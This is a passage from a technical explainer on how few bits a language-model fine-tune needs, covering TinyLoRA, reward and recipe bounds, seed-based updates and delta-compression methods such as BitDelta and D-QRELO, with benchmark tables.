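R determines how strongly each chosen input direction affects each chosen output direction. It has r² entries per matrix, so Qwen2.5 7B needs 196 trained numbers at rank 1 and about 200,000 at rank 32. Anyone with the base model can calculate U, Σ and V, so the file needs to hold only R.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, go a step further with TinyLoRA. They build R from fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u and train only the coefficients c₁ to c_u:

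W′ = W + UΣ(c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … + c_uP_u)Vᵀ

Many weight matrices can share the same coefficients. If all 196 share them and u = 1, training adjusts a single number. Changing that number changes billions of weights across all the matrices, but only along one line through the space of possible models, and the direction of that line is fixed in advance. Morris and colleagues got the best results by keeping two directions of each base matrix. Keeping more directions made training harder.

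| Adapter for Qwen2.5 7B | Trained numbers per matrix | Trained numbers in total | Size at 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 32(n + m) | 81 million | 162 MB |
| LoRA, rank 1 | n + m | 2.5 million | 5 MB |
| LoRA-XS, rank 32 | 1,024 | 200,704 | 401 KB |
| LoRA-XS, rank 1 | 1 | 196 | 392 bytes |
| TinyLoRA, smallest headline result | shared | 13 | 26 bytes |

The receiver of a TinyLoRA adapter also has to reproduce the random matrices, which takes a seed and the same generator, as with randomly pruned deltas. A less obvious difficulty is that SVD software can return a pair of singular vectors, u and v, with either sign, because flipping both leaves their product unchanged. A different sign changes the set of possible updates, so the trained coefficients no longer fit. Kulkarni and colleagues found that different GPU models gave different signs for 7% to 15% of the vectors they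 checked. They solved this by storing singular vectors with the adapter, which takes far more space than the coefficients. A shared rule, such as making the largest entry of each u positive, would solve it without a larger file.

### Learning to reason with 26 bytes

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. They used GRPO, an RL method in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. An answer received a reward only if its final result exactly matched the correct result. The model went through the problems three times, with four answers per problem. For every adapter size, Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each and kept the best rate.

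They repeated the experiment with SFT on worked answers.

| Trained numbers | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training 13 numbers with RL raised the score by 15 points, and at 16 bits each those numbers take up 26 bytes. Training a single number added about four points. The paper's introduction gives the 95% score for 10,000 trained numbers rather than 120. SFT needed at least a million trained numbers to work well, which Morris and colleagues attribute to worked answers containing much more information than rewards.

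They also trained on 8,523 of the hardest problems in a collection drawn from MATH and GSM8K, and tested on six benchmarks, including AMC23 and AIME24, which are sets of American competition problems from 2023 and 2024.

| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Untrained | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All 7.6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
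| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME24 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC23 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

On average, 13 numbers retain 66% of the gain from full training and 196 numbers retain 87%. But on Minerva Math, a test that draws on university science courses, 13 numbers retain only 11%.

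Smaller models and models without instruction tuning need larger adapters. For Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an adapter with 16 numbers retained 29% of the average gain, and one with 252 retained 80%. For Qwen2.5 7B Math, which had extra pretraining on mathematics but no instruction tuning, an adapter with 196 numbers retained 29%, and one with 392 retained 70%.

Morris and colleagues estimate that Llama needs about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen for the same performance. On GSM8K, Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers and needed about 500 (1 KB) to reach 85%. In tests on 3B models, Qwen reached 74% with 100 trained numbers, while Llama reached 60%.

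### Ten models, trained without gradients

With so few numbers to set, training doesn't need gradients, the calculations that normally show how to adjust each weight. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced them with a search method called LlMBO, which only runs the model and counts correct answers:

1. Score the base model several times, along with a few scattered settings of the coefficients.
2. Fit a statistical model that estimates the success rate of untried settings and how uncertain each estimate is.
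3. Use it to pick a promising setting near the best one so far, and score that setting on 256 fresh training problems.
4. Update the estimates and repeat about 400 times, narrowing the search area after a run of failures and widening it after successes.

The comparison of LlMBO with GRPO covered ten models from four families and used the same random matrices for both methods. All weight matrices shared the same coefficients. The next table shows the results with four trained numbers, which take up eight bytes. The scores are averages over answers sampled from each model.

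| Model | GSM8K, base | GRPO | LlMBO | MATH-500, base | GRPO | LlMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.9 | +6.9 | +9.8 | 43.5 | +6.9 | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 46.4 | +11.2 | +16.5 | 44.9 | +8.5 | +12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 90.9 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 72.1 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22.6 | +2.1 | +2.7 | 8.9 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 34.6 | +3.1 | +3.0 | 32.5 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
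| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 63.9 | +1.2 | +0.6 | 45.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 | +1.4 | +1.2 | 5.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5 | −0.6 | +0.0 | 3.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | 18.2 | −1.8 | −1.1 | 10.4 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

With sampled answers, only the two 7B Qwen models without instruction tuning show large gains. LlMBO beat GRPO on those models with about 30% of the compute, but lost its advantage as the adapters grew. At 256 trained parameters, it trailed GRPO by an average of 4.7 points on MATH-500 across the two models.

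The other families could learn from this kind of training, at least with a larger adapter. LoRA at rank 32 raised GSM8K scores under greedy decoding by 18.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.4 for Mistral 7B. It did so even though both models rarely solved the training problems at first, which meant that most groups of four answers were all wrong and gave GRPO no learning signal. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that TinyLoRA's few random directions probably don't include a useful one for these models. DeepSeek 7B gained little even from LoRA.

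Qwen2.5 7B also gained more from larger adapters. GRPO training raised its MATH-500 score by 6.9 points with four trained parameters, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with a rank-32 LoRA adapter, which has 81 million. The 256 parameters take up 512 bytes and achieve 59% of LoRA's gain.

### New skills or existing ones?

Twenty-six bytes can hold a short phrase of text, but not methods for solving mathematics problems. One could therefore object that these adapters teach the model nothing and only bring out skills it already had, an effect known as elicitation. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the base model may already store the knowledge, and that training may only change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer.

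The model's scores before further training support the objection because they vary with the set-up. Morris and colleagues measured 76% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in one set-up and list 88.2% in another. Kulkarni and colleagues measured 91.7% for the same model when it always chose the most likely token. Part of the 15-point gain from training 13 numbers may therefore come from adapting to a particular prompt, sampling method or answer format.

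The same problem affects the harder tests. Kulkarni and colleagues report an average score of 51.4 for the untrained model across the six benchmarks, slightly above the 50.1 that Morris and colleagues report after training 13 numbers. The two papers used different prompts and graders, so this isn't a direct comparison. But Morris and colleagues took their scores for the untrained and fully trained models from an earlier paper by Zeng and colleagues, so differences in testing could also have widened the gap they report between the untrained model and the adapters.

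Results for Qwen2.5 7B without instruction tuning point the same way. Before GRPO, the model scored 43.5 on MATH-500 when it sampled its answers and 64.0 when it always chose the most likely token. Training 256 numbers with GRPO raised the sampled score to 60.4, still below 64.0, so much of the gain may come from making the model pick its most likely answers more often. LoRA at rank 32 reached 72.0, which this effect alone is less likely to explain.

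Training only two parameters raised Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B's GSM8K score by 27 points, partly because it stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly in many of its answers. The model could evidently solve those problems already but often failed to finish.

**Qwen's pretraining data.** Morris and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. If it had memorised benchmark answers, the adapters might help it recall them rather than reason better. The weak results on Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek fit this explanation, but they could also come from other differences in architecture or training. General exposure to mathematics may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek Math 7B also had extra pretraining on mathematics, and four trained numbers didn't improve its sampled answers on GSM8K or MATH-500. When the model always chose the most likely token,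 however, LlMBO raised its GSM8K score by 7.4 points. Tests on problems written after Qwen2.5's release in September 2024 would help settle the question, but both papers use only older benchmarks.

The adapter may only elicit skills the base model already has. That would limit what the results prove, but anyone who can download the base could still use the adapter to get the improvement. Full RL training of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct gained only about five points more on average than the 13-parameter adapter. If the adapter's gain is elicitation, most of what full training added on these tests probably was too. The objection matters more for fine-tunes that add facts or methods the base never learned, such as a firm's private records. Neither paper tests such fine-tunes, and Morris and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend beyond mathematics.

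### Compressing a delta and finding a substitute

A small adapter may perform as well as full fine-tuning even when the full delta is hard to compress, so good results with adapters don't show that full deltas compress well. Many different settings of the weights give similar answers, and adapter training can find any delta that scores well, whereas a compression method has to approximate the particular delta that full fine-tuning produced.

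Mukherjee and colleagues found that deltas from full RL runs have almost full rank, yet Morris and colleagues recovered most of the gain from full RL with rank-2 updates. Full RL may move the weights in many directions that make little difference to the scores.

A compressed full fine-tune can also outperform a LoRA adapter of similar size. In the SFT experiments by Ping and colleagues, the compressed fine-tune kept nearly all of its gain in programming. A LoRA adapter trained on the same data achieved about a fifth of that gain on HumanEval and about half on MBPP. Full fine-tuning may find a good solution that training under tight limits misses, even if that solution can later be compressed into a small file.

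Compression needs the fine-tuned weights and at most some sample text. Training a substitute takes more computing and needs either the original training problems with a way to grade answers, or the fine-tuned model as a teacher. The substitute also reproduces only what its training rewards. An adapter that matches a fine-tune on GSM8K may differ from it in tone, safety behaviour or knowledge of other subjects, whereas a good compressed delta preserves much of the fine-tune's behaviour in these areas too.

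A firm that tries and fails to compress its delta therefore learns little about how small its fine-tune could become. The method could not describe those particular weights in fewer bits, but a much smaller adapter might still provide the ability the firm wants to protect.

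## How many bits a fine-tune needs in principle

Every file size so far is an upper limit, because a better method might produce a smaller file. In information theory, the description length of a fine-tune given its base is the length of the shortest program that takes the base weights as input and outputs the fine-tuned weights. This measure does not depend on the compression method.

No algorithm can compute this length in general. Lower bounds are also hard to prove, because a delta that looks random may still have a short description, and another delta that performs about as well may have an even shorter one.

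### The recipe bound

Anyone who has the base, the training data, the code, the settings and the random seeds can repeat the fine-tuning. If training is deterministic, the result is the same set of weights, so

description length ≤ data + code + settings + seeds

Repeating a fine-tune exactly takes some care, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order. A careless rerun would give slightly different weights, though the model would probably perform about as well.

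The data usually takes up most of the space. Prequential coding compresses it with the model being trained. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the base model's predictions, then the sender and receiver both train on that batch. The sender encodes the next batch using the updated model, and so on. A token takes log₂(1/p) bits if the model gave it probability p, so the total is the sum of the training losses in bits. By the end, the receiver has both the data and the fine-tuned model.

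Suppose the loss averages 3 bits per token and the model has 8 billion parameters. The small set below is about the size of Dolly-15K, a public collection of instructions with answers.

| Training set | Tokens per example | Compressed data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 examples | 200 | 1.1 MB | 0.001 |
| 14 million examples | 200 | 1.05 GB | 1.05 |
| 14 million examples | 1,000 | 5.25 GB | 5.25 |

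For the small set, the recipe is about a thousandth of the size of a one-bit delta. For 14 million short examples, the two are about the same size. With longer examples, the recipe is five times as large as the delta, so the bound still holds but is no longer useful.

The recipe can be much shorter if the receiver can get the data elsewhere. It only has to name a public data set, and if a public model wrote the answers, the prompts and seeds are enough to regenerate them. The recipe still has to contain any private facts.

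This approach requires another training run, which takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, one pass over the small set would take six minutes, and one pass over the large set with long examples would take nearly 500 hours.

A recipe's size also includes bits for details of the data that the model never learns. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) estimates the model's share by taking the bits needed to encode the data during training and subtracting the bits needed to encode the same data with the finished model. If the loss averaged 3 bits per token during training and the finished model needs 2.8, the estimate for the 3 million tokens of the small set would be 600,000 bits, or 75 kB. The paper presents this as a crude estimate, and the method doesn't produce a file that could be used to rebuild the model.

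*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a code that avoids most of this waste. A student model generates candidate training texts from a shared seed. A teacher model, trained on the real data, selects one so that the selected texts follow the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on that text. The file records only which candidate the teacher selected. Recording each selection takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so text on which the two agree adds almost nothing to the file.

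For models with 100 million parameters, this method used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. Language models trained from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter had a code length of about one bit per parameter. For a fine-tune, the student could start from the base model and the file could encode only what fine-tuning added, but Qiu and colleagues do not test this. Their method is mainly a way to measure information. Decoding takes about as much compute as a training run, and the number of candidates the sender must try grows exponentially with the divergence, so they calculate the length of the file without producing it.

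### The reward bound

In RL, the model writes its own training text. A receiver with the base, the prompts, the code and the seeds can regenerate the first batch of answers exactly, and lacks only the rewards. With those, the receiver can make the same update and generate the next batch. A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit, as Morris and colleagues point out in their paper on TinyLoRA. For their run on hard mathematics problems, this gives

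8,523 problems × 3 epochs × 8 answers = 204,552 bits, or about 26 kB

The receiver also needs the prompts and seeds, but these prompts are public. Predictable rewards carry less than one bit each. If 90% of answers were correct, each reward would carry 0.47 bits on average, and the total would fall to 12 kB. Sending the correct answers instead would let the receiver calculate every reward. At 20 bits each, the answers would take 21 kB however long training lasted.

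The bound applies whether RL trains 13 numbers or every weight. The exact delta of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 1.3 GB by the earlier estimate for a gentle RL run, roughly 50,000 times as much as these rewards. Most of that file would be information the receiver could obtain by rerunning the training.

This bit count covers only the information that rewards add. Graded scores carry more bits than pass/fail rewards. A model that searches a private database during training also receives outside text, which the description of the fine-tune must include.

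#### Why supervised fine-tuning may need more

Morris and colleagues use this argument to explain why SFT worked poorly with very small adapters. A worked answer contains the method that solves the problem and a particular wording, layout and order of steps. The data doesn't show which of these features matter, so SFT trains the model to reproduce them all. In RL, features that lead to correct answers are correlated with higher rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out over many samples.

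At 3 bits per token, 8,523 worked answers of 200 tokens each would contain 5.1 million bits, 25 times the reward bound for the same problems. This is an upper limit on what a model could learn from SFT on those answers. Morris and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis. The source of the answers may matter more than the training method. If a model generates its own answers and SFT uses only the correct ones, the outside information is again at most one bit per answer.

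#### Fewer bits than the rewards

Search methods can use even less information. Kulkarni and colleagues report that LlMBO, when trained on greedy accuracy, passed GRPO's final greedy accuracy after about 2,000 answers on average across the 7B and 8B models, while GRPO used 101,000. That lowers the reward bound from 12.6 kB to 250 bytes. LlMBO uses only the number of correct answers in each batch of 256, which takes about 8 bits, so eight batches would supply about 64 bits, or 8 bytes. GRPO cannot train on greedy accuracy directly, so the comparison favours LlMBO.

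Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, wrote out complete descriptions for four fine-tunes of Qwen3.5 4B:

1. Train a LoRA adapter of rank 64 with RL, as a teacher.
2. Train a TinyLoRA student to match the teacher's token probabilities on text the student writes. It has 16 trained numbers in each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in total.
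3. Round every number to one of five shared values.
4. Compress the list, giving common values shorter codes.

The finished descriptions took 3,426 bits for programming, 3,710 for general knowledge, 7,726 for mathematics and 7,987 for database queries. All four are under a kilobyte. Each teacher had received rewards for 102,400 answers, so for the three subjects with yes-or-no rewards, the student's description is 13 to 30 times smaller than the reward bound.

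The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, but that figure includes what the base could already do. A more useful measure is the minimum accuracy on new problems from the same source, which Zhu and colleagues prove with 95% confidence. It is 9 to 51 points above the base's score. A short description makes such a proof possible because it leaves little room for memorised answers. The mathematics teacher trained on at most 12,800 problems, so 7,726 bits is about 0.6 bits per problem.

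Yes-or-no rewards teach facts very slowly. A random ten-digit number contains 33 bits, so a model would need at least 33 guesses to learn it. In practice it would need far more, because a blind guess at the whole number is right once in ten billion attempts and a wrong guess reveals almost nothing.

### The rate-distortion bound

Rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits that can restore data to within a given error. Suppose the entries of a delta are independent draws from a bell curve with variance σ². Before reading the file, the receiver's uncertainty about an entry is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits. If the restored values have a mean squared error of D, the remaining uncertainty is at most ½ log₂(2πeD), because a bell curve has the most uncertainty for a given variance. The file has to supply the difference, so at R bits per entry

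R ≥ ½ log₂(σ² ÷ D), which means D ≥ σ² × 2^(−2R)

At 0.2 bits per parameter, at least 2^(−0.4), or 76%, of the delta's squared size remains as error.

| Bits per parameter | Most any method can recover | What a simple method recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24% | 5% (a random 5% of entries at 4 bits) |
| 1 | 75% | 64% (signs and one scale) |
| 2 | 94% | 87% (two passes of signs) |

UltraDelta uses 0.2 bits per parameter if a seed supplies the positions of the delta entries it keeps. Wang, Ye and colleagues found that WizardMath 7B lost only a little accuracy on GSM8K at that rate. If its base model scores near the 13.57 that Liu and colleagues measured for Llama 2 7B, the compressed version kept about 90% of the gain from fine-tuning. To the extent that the delta's entries are bell-shaped and independent, most of its squared size does not affect that score.

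A fine-tune could lose other things, such as private facts, along with the missing 76%, and a mathematics test would not detect the loss.

Real deltas can be compressed further than the formula allows, because their entries are not fully independent. Squared error also predicts a model's behaviour poorly. If only one direction in a hundred affected the model's answers, a compressor could use all its bits on those directions. At 0.2 bits per parameter, each would get 20 bits, enough to store the change along it very precisely. The formula's minimum therefore applies to copying independent, normally distributed weights, not to preserving what the model can do.

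It also appears to contradict the reward bound, but the two are consistent because an RL delta can look random without being random. If the delta were random, 26 kB would recover less than 0.004% of its squared size for a model with 8 billion parameters. A receiver who reruns the training from 26 kB of rewards recovers all of it. Like the output of a pseudorandom generator, the delta is determined by a short input, but the receiver has to repeat the computation to reproduce it.

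### Storing an update as seeds and scalars

Some training methods produce a short description as they run. The best known is MeZO, which Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* to save memory. Each step works as follows:

1. Use a seed to generate a random number z for every weight.
2. Measure the loss with all the weights shifted by +εz, where ε is a small constant, and again with them shifted by −εz.
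3. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2ε. The result is a single number, the slope of the loss in that random direction.
4. Move every weight by −(learning rate) × slope × z.

Only the slope depends on the training data. One master seed can generate the seeds for all the steps, so the file only has to contain that seed and one slope per step. For a model with 66 billion parameters, 20,000 steps at two bytes each take 40 kB, while a LoRA adapter for the same model takes 38 MB. The receiver has to spend time regenerating the random numbers, but doesn't need the training data or any further runs of the model.

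Malladi and colleagues trained OPT 13B with MeZO on 1,000 examples per task. MeZO came within one point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on seven of eleven tasks.

| Task | Base | Ordinary fine-tuning | MeZO | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 58.8 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 98% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 46.2 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 99% |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 14.6 | 31.3 | 30.9 | 98% |
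| CB (does a text imply a statement?) | 46.4 | 83.9 | 67.9 | 57% |
| MultiRC (questions with several correct answers) | 46.9 | 71.1 | 60.1 | 55% |

A MeZO file grows with every step. FedKSeed, from Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models*, avoids this by reusing a fixed set of up to 4,096 seeds. It adds up all the slopes that belong to the same seed, so the final weights are

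W = W_base − η × (a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_Kz_K)

where η is the learning rate and a₁ to a_K are the sums. The method serves to train one model across many devices without moving their data. Each device exchanges 17,988 bytes per round, which matches 4,096 four-byte sums, a four-byte seed and 200 new updates of eight bytes each. The model itself needs only the sums and the seed, about 16.4 kB.

On Natural Instructions, LLaMA 3B scored 29.77 with FedKSeed, 28.13 with LoRA and 27.88 with ordinary training of all the weights. The scores measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference. Qin and colleagues do not list base model scores alongside these, so it is unclear how much each method gained over the base model. Using more than 4,096 seeds did not improve the scores, and using too few lowered them.

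### Intrinsic dimension

FedKSeed changes every weight, but only along combinations of 4,096 random directions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had already measured how many such directions a task needs. They froze the base model and trained only d numbers, which a fixed random projection mapped to changes in all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning.

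Fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large needed 207 numbers for MRPC, the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 for QQP, the same task for pairs of questions. QQP has about 100 times as many training examples but needed less than four times as many numbers. At four bytes each, the numbers take 0.8 kB for MRPC and 3.1 kB for QQP.

Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the intrinsic dimension as the description length of a task given the base model. For BERT-Base on MRPC, it was 1,608. It falls as pretraining goes on and tends to be lower for larger models, which suggests that a better base leaves less for the fine-tune to specify.

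The 90% threshold is lenient. On a balanced two-choice task where full fine-tuning scores 90%, it requires 81%, which is 78% of the gain over guessing. Random projections are also a crude way to choose directions, so the true minimum may be lower. The size in bits also depends on how many bits each number needs. Zhu and colleagues needed only one or two bits for each of their 3,984 numbers, whereas Morris and colleagues found that 32 bits per number worked best at a given file size for adapters under a kilobyte.

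None of these tasks requires the model to learn new facts. SQuAD supplies the passage with each question, and judging whether two sentences match uses knowledge of language that the base model already has.

### New facts and memorisation capacity

Facts that the base model cannot predict set a lower limit on the size of the compressed delta. If a fine-tune can reproduce a million random 50-bit codes, anyone with the base and the compressed delta can recover the codes, so the delta must contain at least 50 million bits, or 6.25 MB. Facts that the base can partly predict require fewer bits.

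| Form of the fine-tune | Size | Most 50-bit facts it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA, 13 numbers | 26 bytes | 4 |
| Largest student from Zhu and colleagues | 998 bytes | 159 |
| FedKSeed, 4,096 seeds | 16.4 kB | 2,600 |
| MeZO, 20,000 steps | 40 kB | 6,400 |
| 0.2 bits per parameter, 8B model | 200 MB | 32 million |
| 1 bit per parameter, 8B model | 1 GB | 160 million |

Training may store far fewer facts than these limits allow. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much small GPT-style models can hold by training them on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They calculated what a model memorised as the information in the strings minus the number of bits needed to encode them using the trained model. This amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter as they added more strings. Switching from 16-bit to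 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored nothing.

Other experiments give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar test on a different set of transformers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Including the earlier, higher figure, these estimates come to between 0.8 and 3.6 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters.

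The small instruction set takes only 1.1 MB when compressed, so the recipe sets a much lower limit on the size of that fine-tune than the model's capacity does. The 14 million long examples take 5.25 GB, which exceeds even the highest estimate of the model's capacity, so the model could not memorise them all. How much it could add during fine-tuning is uncertain, because these experiments trained models from scratch, and a base model may already have used much of its capacity.

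## Why heavily trained models compress less well

Most of the fine-tunes used to test pruning, sign-only storage and low-rank methods were trained on modest amounts of data. A model can learn far more from 14 million examples than from 15,000, so its delta should be harder to compress. Li and colleagues tested this in 2026 and found that methods that had seemed almost lossless lost much of what heavy fine-tuning had added.

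### More data, larger deltas

Four fine-tuning runs of Llama 3.1 8B used the same settings but different amounts of data, from 100,000 to 14 million examples from OpenMathInstruct-2, a public collection of mathematics problems with worked answers. The last column below shows the mean singular value divided by the mean entry.

| Training examples | Mean absolute delta entry | Mean singular value | Ratio |
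|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00049 | 0.0181 | 37 |
| 300,000 | 0.00105 | 0.0553 | 53 |
| 5 million | 0.00149 | 0.0967 | 65 |
| 14 million | 0.00215 | 0.1266 | 59 |

The delta entries became 4.4 times larger with 140 times as much training data. As the training set grew, BitDelta and Delta-CoMe both retained less of the gain from fine-tuning. BitDelta keeps only the signs, at one bit per parameter, while Delta-CoMe gives more bits to the strongest directions and used two bits per parameter here. On OpenMath2, a fine-tune of the same base on the same collection, BitDelta retained 40% of the gain on GSM8K and 32% on the harder MATH problems, compared with 64% to 96% on GSM8K for the fine-tunes from 2023.

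The newer base model does not explain the poorer compression. In *Skill Weaving*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained three lighter fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on the model's own answers. On average across mathematics, programming and science tests, BitDelta retained 75% of the fine-tunes' gain and Delta-CoMe retained 97%.

### Results on recent models

Li and colleagues also compressed eight published models whose delta entries average 0.0024 in absolute value. Four of them come from distillation: DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on answers written by its reasoning model R1. For the distillation into Qwen3 8B, gain retained on AIME 2024 works out as follows:

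- BitDelta, one bit: (8.13 − 7.78) ÷ (45.56 − 7.78) = 0.35 ÷ 37.78 = 1%
- Delta-CoMe, two bits: (37.83 − 7.78) ÷ 37.78 = 80%
- D-QRELO, two bits: (42.33 − 7.78) ÷ 37.78 = 91%

Li and colleagues propose a method called D-QRELO. The next table shows the same calculation for other models and tests. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit.

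| Fine-tune and test | Base | Fine-tune | BitDelta | Delta-CoMe | D-QRELO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 into Qwen3 8B, GPQA | 27.61 | 61.28 | 35% | 87% | 95% |
| R1 into Qwen2.5 32B, MATH | 62.40 | 92.65 | −131% | 85% | 99% |
| R1 into Qwen2.5 32B, AIME 2024 | 8.33 | 67.50 | −14% | 76% | 92% |
| R1 into Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 2.60 | 89.55 | 11% | 49% | 88% |
| R1 into Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 0 | 44.17 | 2% | 13% | 54% |
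| OpenMath2, MATH | 2.6 | 61.2 | 32% | 82% | 94% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 16.79 | 40.46 | −10% | 67% | 77% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct, IFEval | 39.37 | 83.18 | 74% | 98% | 101% |

Averaged over the five models in the main comparison, BitDelta lost 56% of the gain from fine-tuning, Delta-CoMe 14% and D-QRELO 6%. Among the simpler methods at two bits, low-rank approximation lost 36%, magnitude pruning 53% and random pruning 86%. One of the five, the image-and-text model Qwen2-VL, has no base scores. The published averages match a base score of zero for that model, which makes every method's loss look smaller. Without Qwen2-VL, the losses are about 65% for BitDelta, 15% for Delta-CoMe and 7% for D-QRELO.

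The comparison puts BitDelta at a disadvantage. It had half as many bits as the others. Its scores are also identical to those for plain, untuned signs elsewhere in the paper, so Li and colleagues probably skipped the stage that tunes the scale factors. In older fine-tunes, that stage often recovered much of the loss.

Published results for BitDelta also differ sharply on the R1 distillation into Qwen2.5 14B. Li and colleagues report a MATH score of 20.95, far below the base model's 64.15. *Principled SVD-based Delta Compression via Quantization Error Minimization* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 82.8 on MATH-500 for the same distillation, above the 76.4 it reports for the base. But in the same paper, BitDelta scored only 1.4 on that test for the 7B distillation, whose base scores 70.6. One-bit signs therefore seem unreliable on these models and can destroy abilities the base already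 had, but how often they fail depends on details such as tuning and how the model samples its answers.

### Signs first, then a low-rank correction

D-QRELO uses no sample text and no training. For each delta matrix, it works as follows:

1. Keep the sign of every entry and multiply all the signs by the mean absolute entry, as in the first stage of BitDelta.
2. Subtract the result from the true delta, which leaves a matrix of errors.
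3. Apply SVD to the errors and keep the strongest r directions at 16 bits per number.
4. Add the signs and this low-rank correction together to restore the delta.

The signs take one bit per parameter. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a correction with 128 directions takes one more.

The two-by-three delta from the explanation of BitDelta shows the effect of a rank-1 correction.

```
delta         signs × 4      correction           restored
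 3  −1   2     4  −4   4     −0.3   3.4  −1.1      3.7  −0.6   2.9
−4   9  −5    −4   4  −4     −0.5   4.7  −1.6     −4.5   8.7  −5.6
```

The total squared error falls from 40 to about 2, or from 29% of the delta's squared size to 1.5%. This small example exaggerates the benefit because the matrix has only two directions, and the correction covers one of them. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent, normally distributed entries, a correction with 128 directions would reduce the relative squared error only from 36% to about 32%. Using the same space for a second pass of signs instead would reduce it to about 13%. D-QRELO's good results therefore suggest that the errors in real deltas have a few strong directions.

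Li and colleagues also reversed the order, starting with a low-rank approximation and then storing the signs of what was left.

| Method | Bits per parameter | Average share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank only | 1 | 59% |
| Low-rank only | 2 | 36% |
| Signs only | 1 | 56% |
| Low-rank, then signs | 2 | 9% |
| Signs, then low-rank | 2 | 6% |

Combining the two methods matters much more than their order. Li and colleagues argue that D-QRELO's order works better because taking signs first narrows the numerical range, which leaves errors better suited to SVD. But the reverse order did slightly better on three of the twelve tests, including AIME 2024, and the largest differences in favour of signs first came from OpenMath2. The experiment also leaves out the obvious alternative, two passes of signs, so it doesn't show that a low-rank correction is the best use of the second bit.

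Differences of a few points between the better methods may be noise. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and on Qwen3-30B Instruct, D-QRELO once retained less of the gain when allowed a larger file. It also scored 75.88 on MMLU-Pro for that model, above the uncompressed model's 74.13.

The weakest results come from the distillation into Llama 3.1 8B. Compressing only its normalisation layers, which hold small vectors that rescale the values passing through the model, lowered its scores substantially. D-QRELO keeps only the largest entries in these vectors. In a Llama model of this size, the vectors contain about 266,000 numbers, so storing them in full would take only roughly 0.5 MB and would probably have avoided part of the loss.

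### Is size the cause?

Li and colleagues attribute the failure of older methods to the size of the delta: larger entries produce larger errors. This is true of the absolute error. Multiplying every entry by c leaves the signs unchanged and multiplies their scale factor by c, so the squared error grows by c². But the squared size of the delta also grows by c², which gives

relative squared error = (c² × error) ÷ (c² × size) = error ÷ size

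The same holds for a low-rank approximation. Scaling up a delta therefore doesn't increase the relative error of its compressed copy, so size alone cannot explain the failure.

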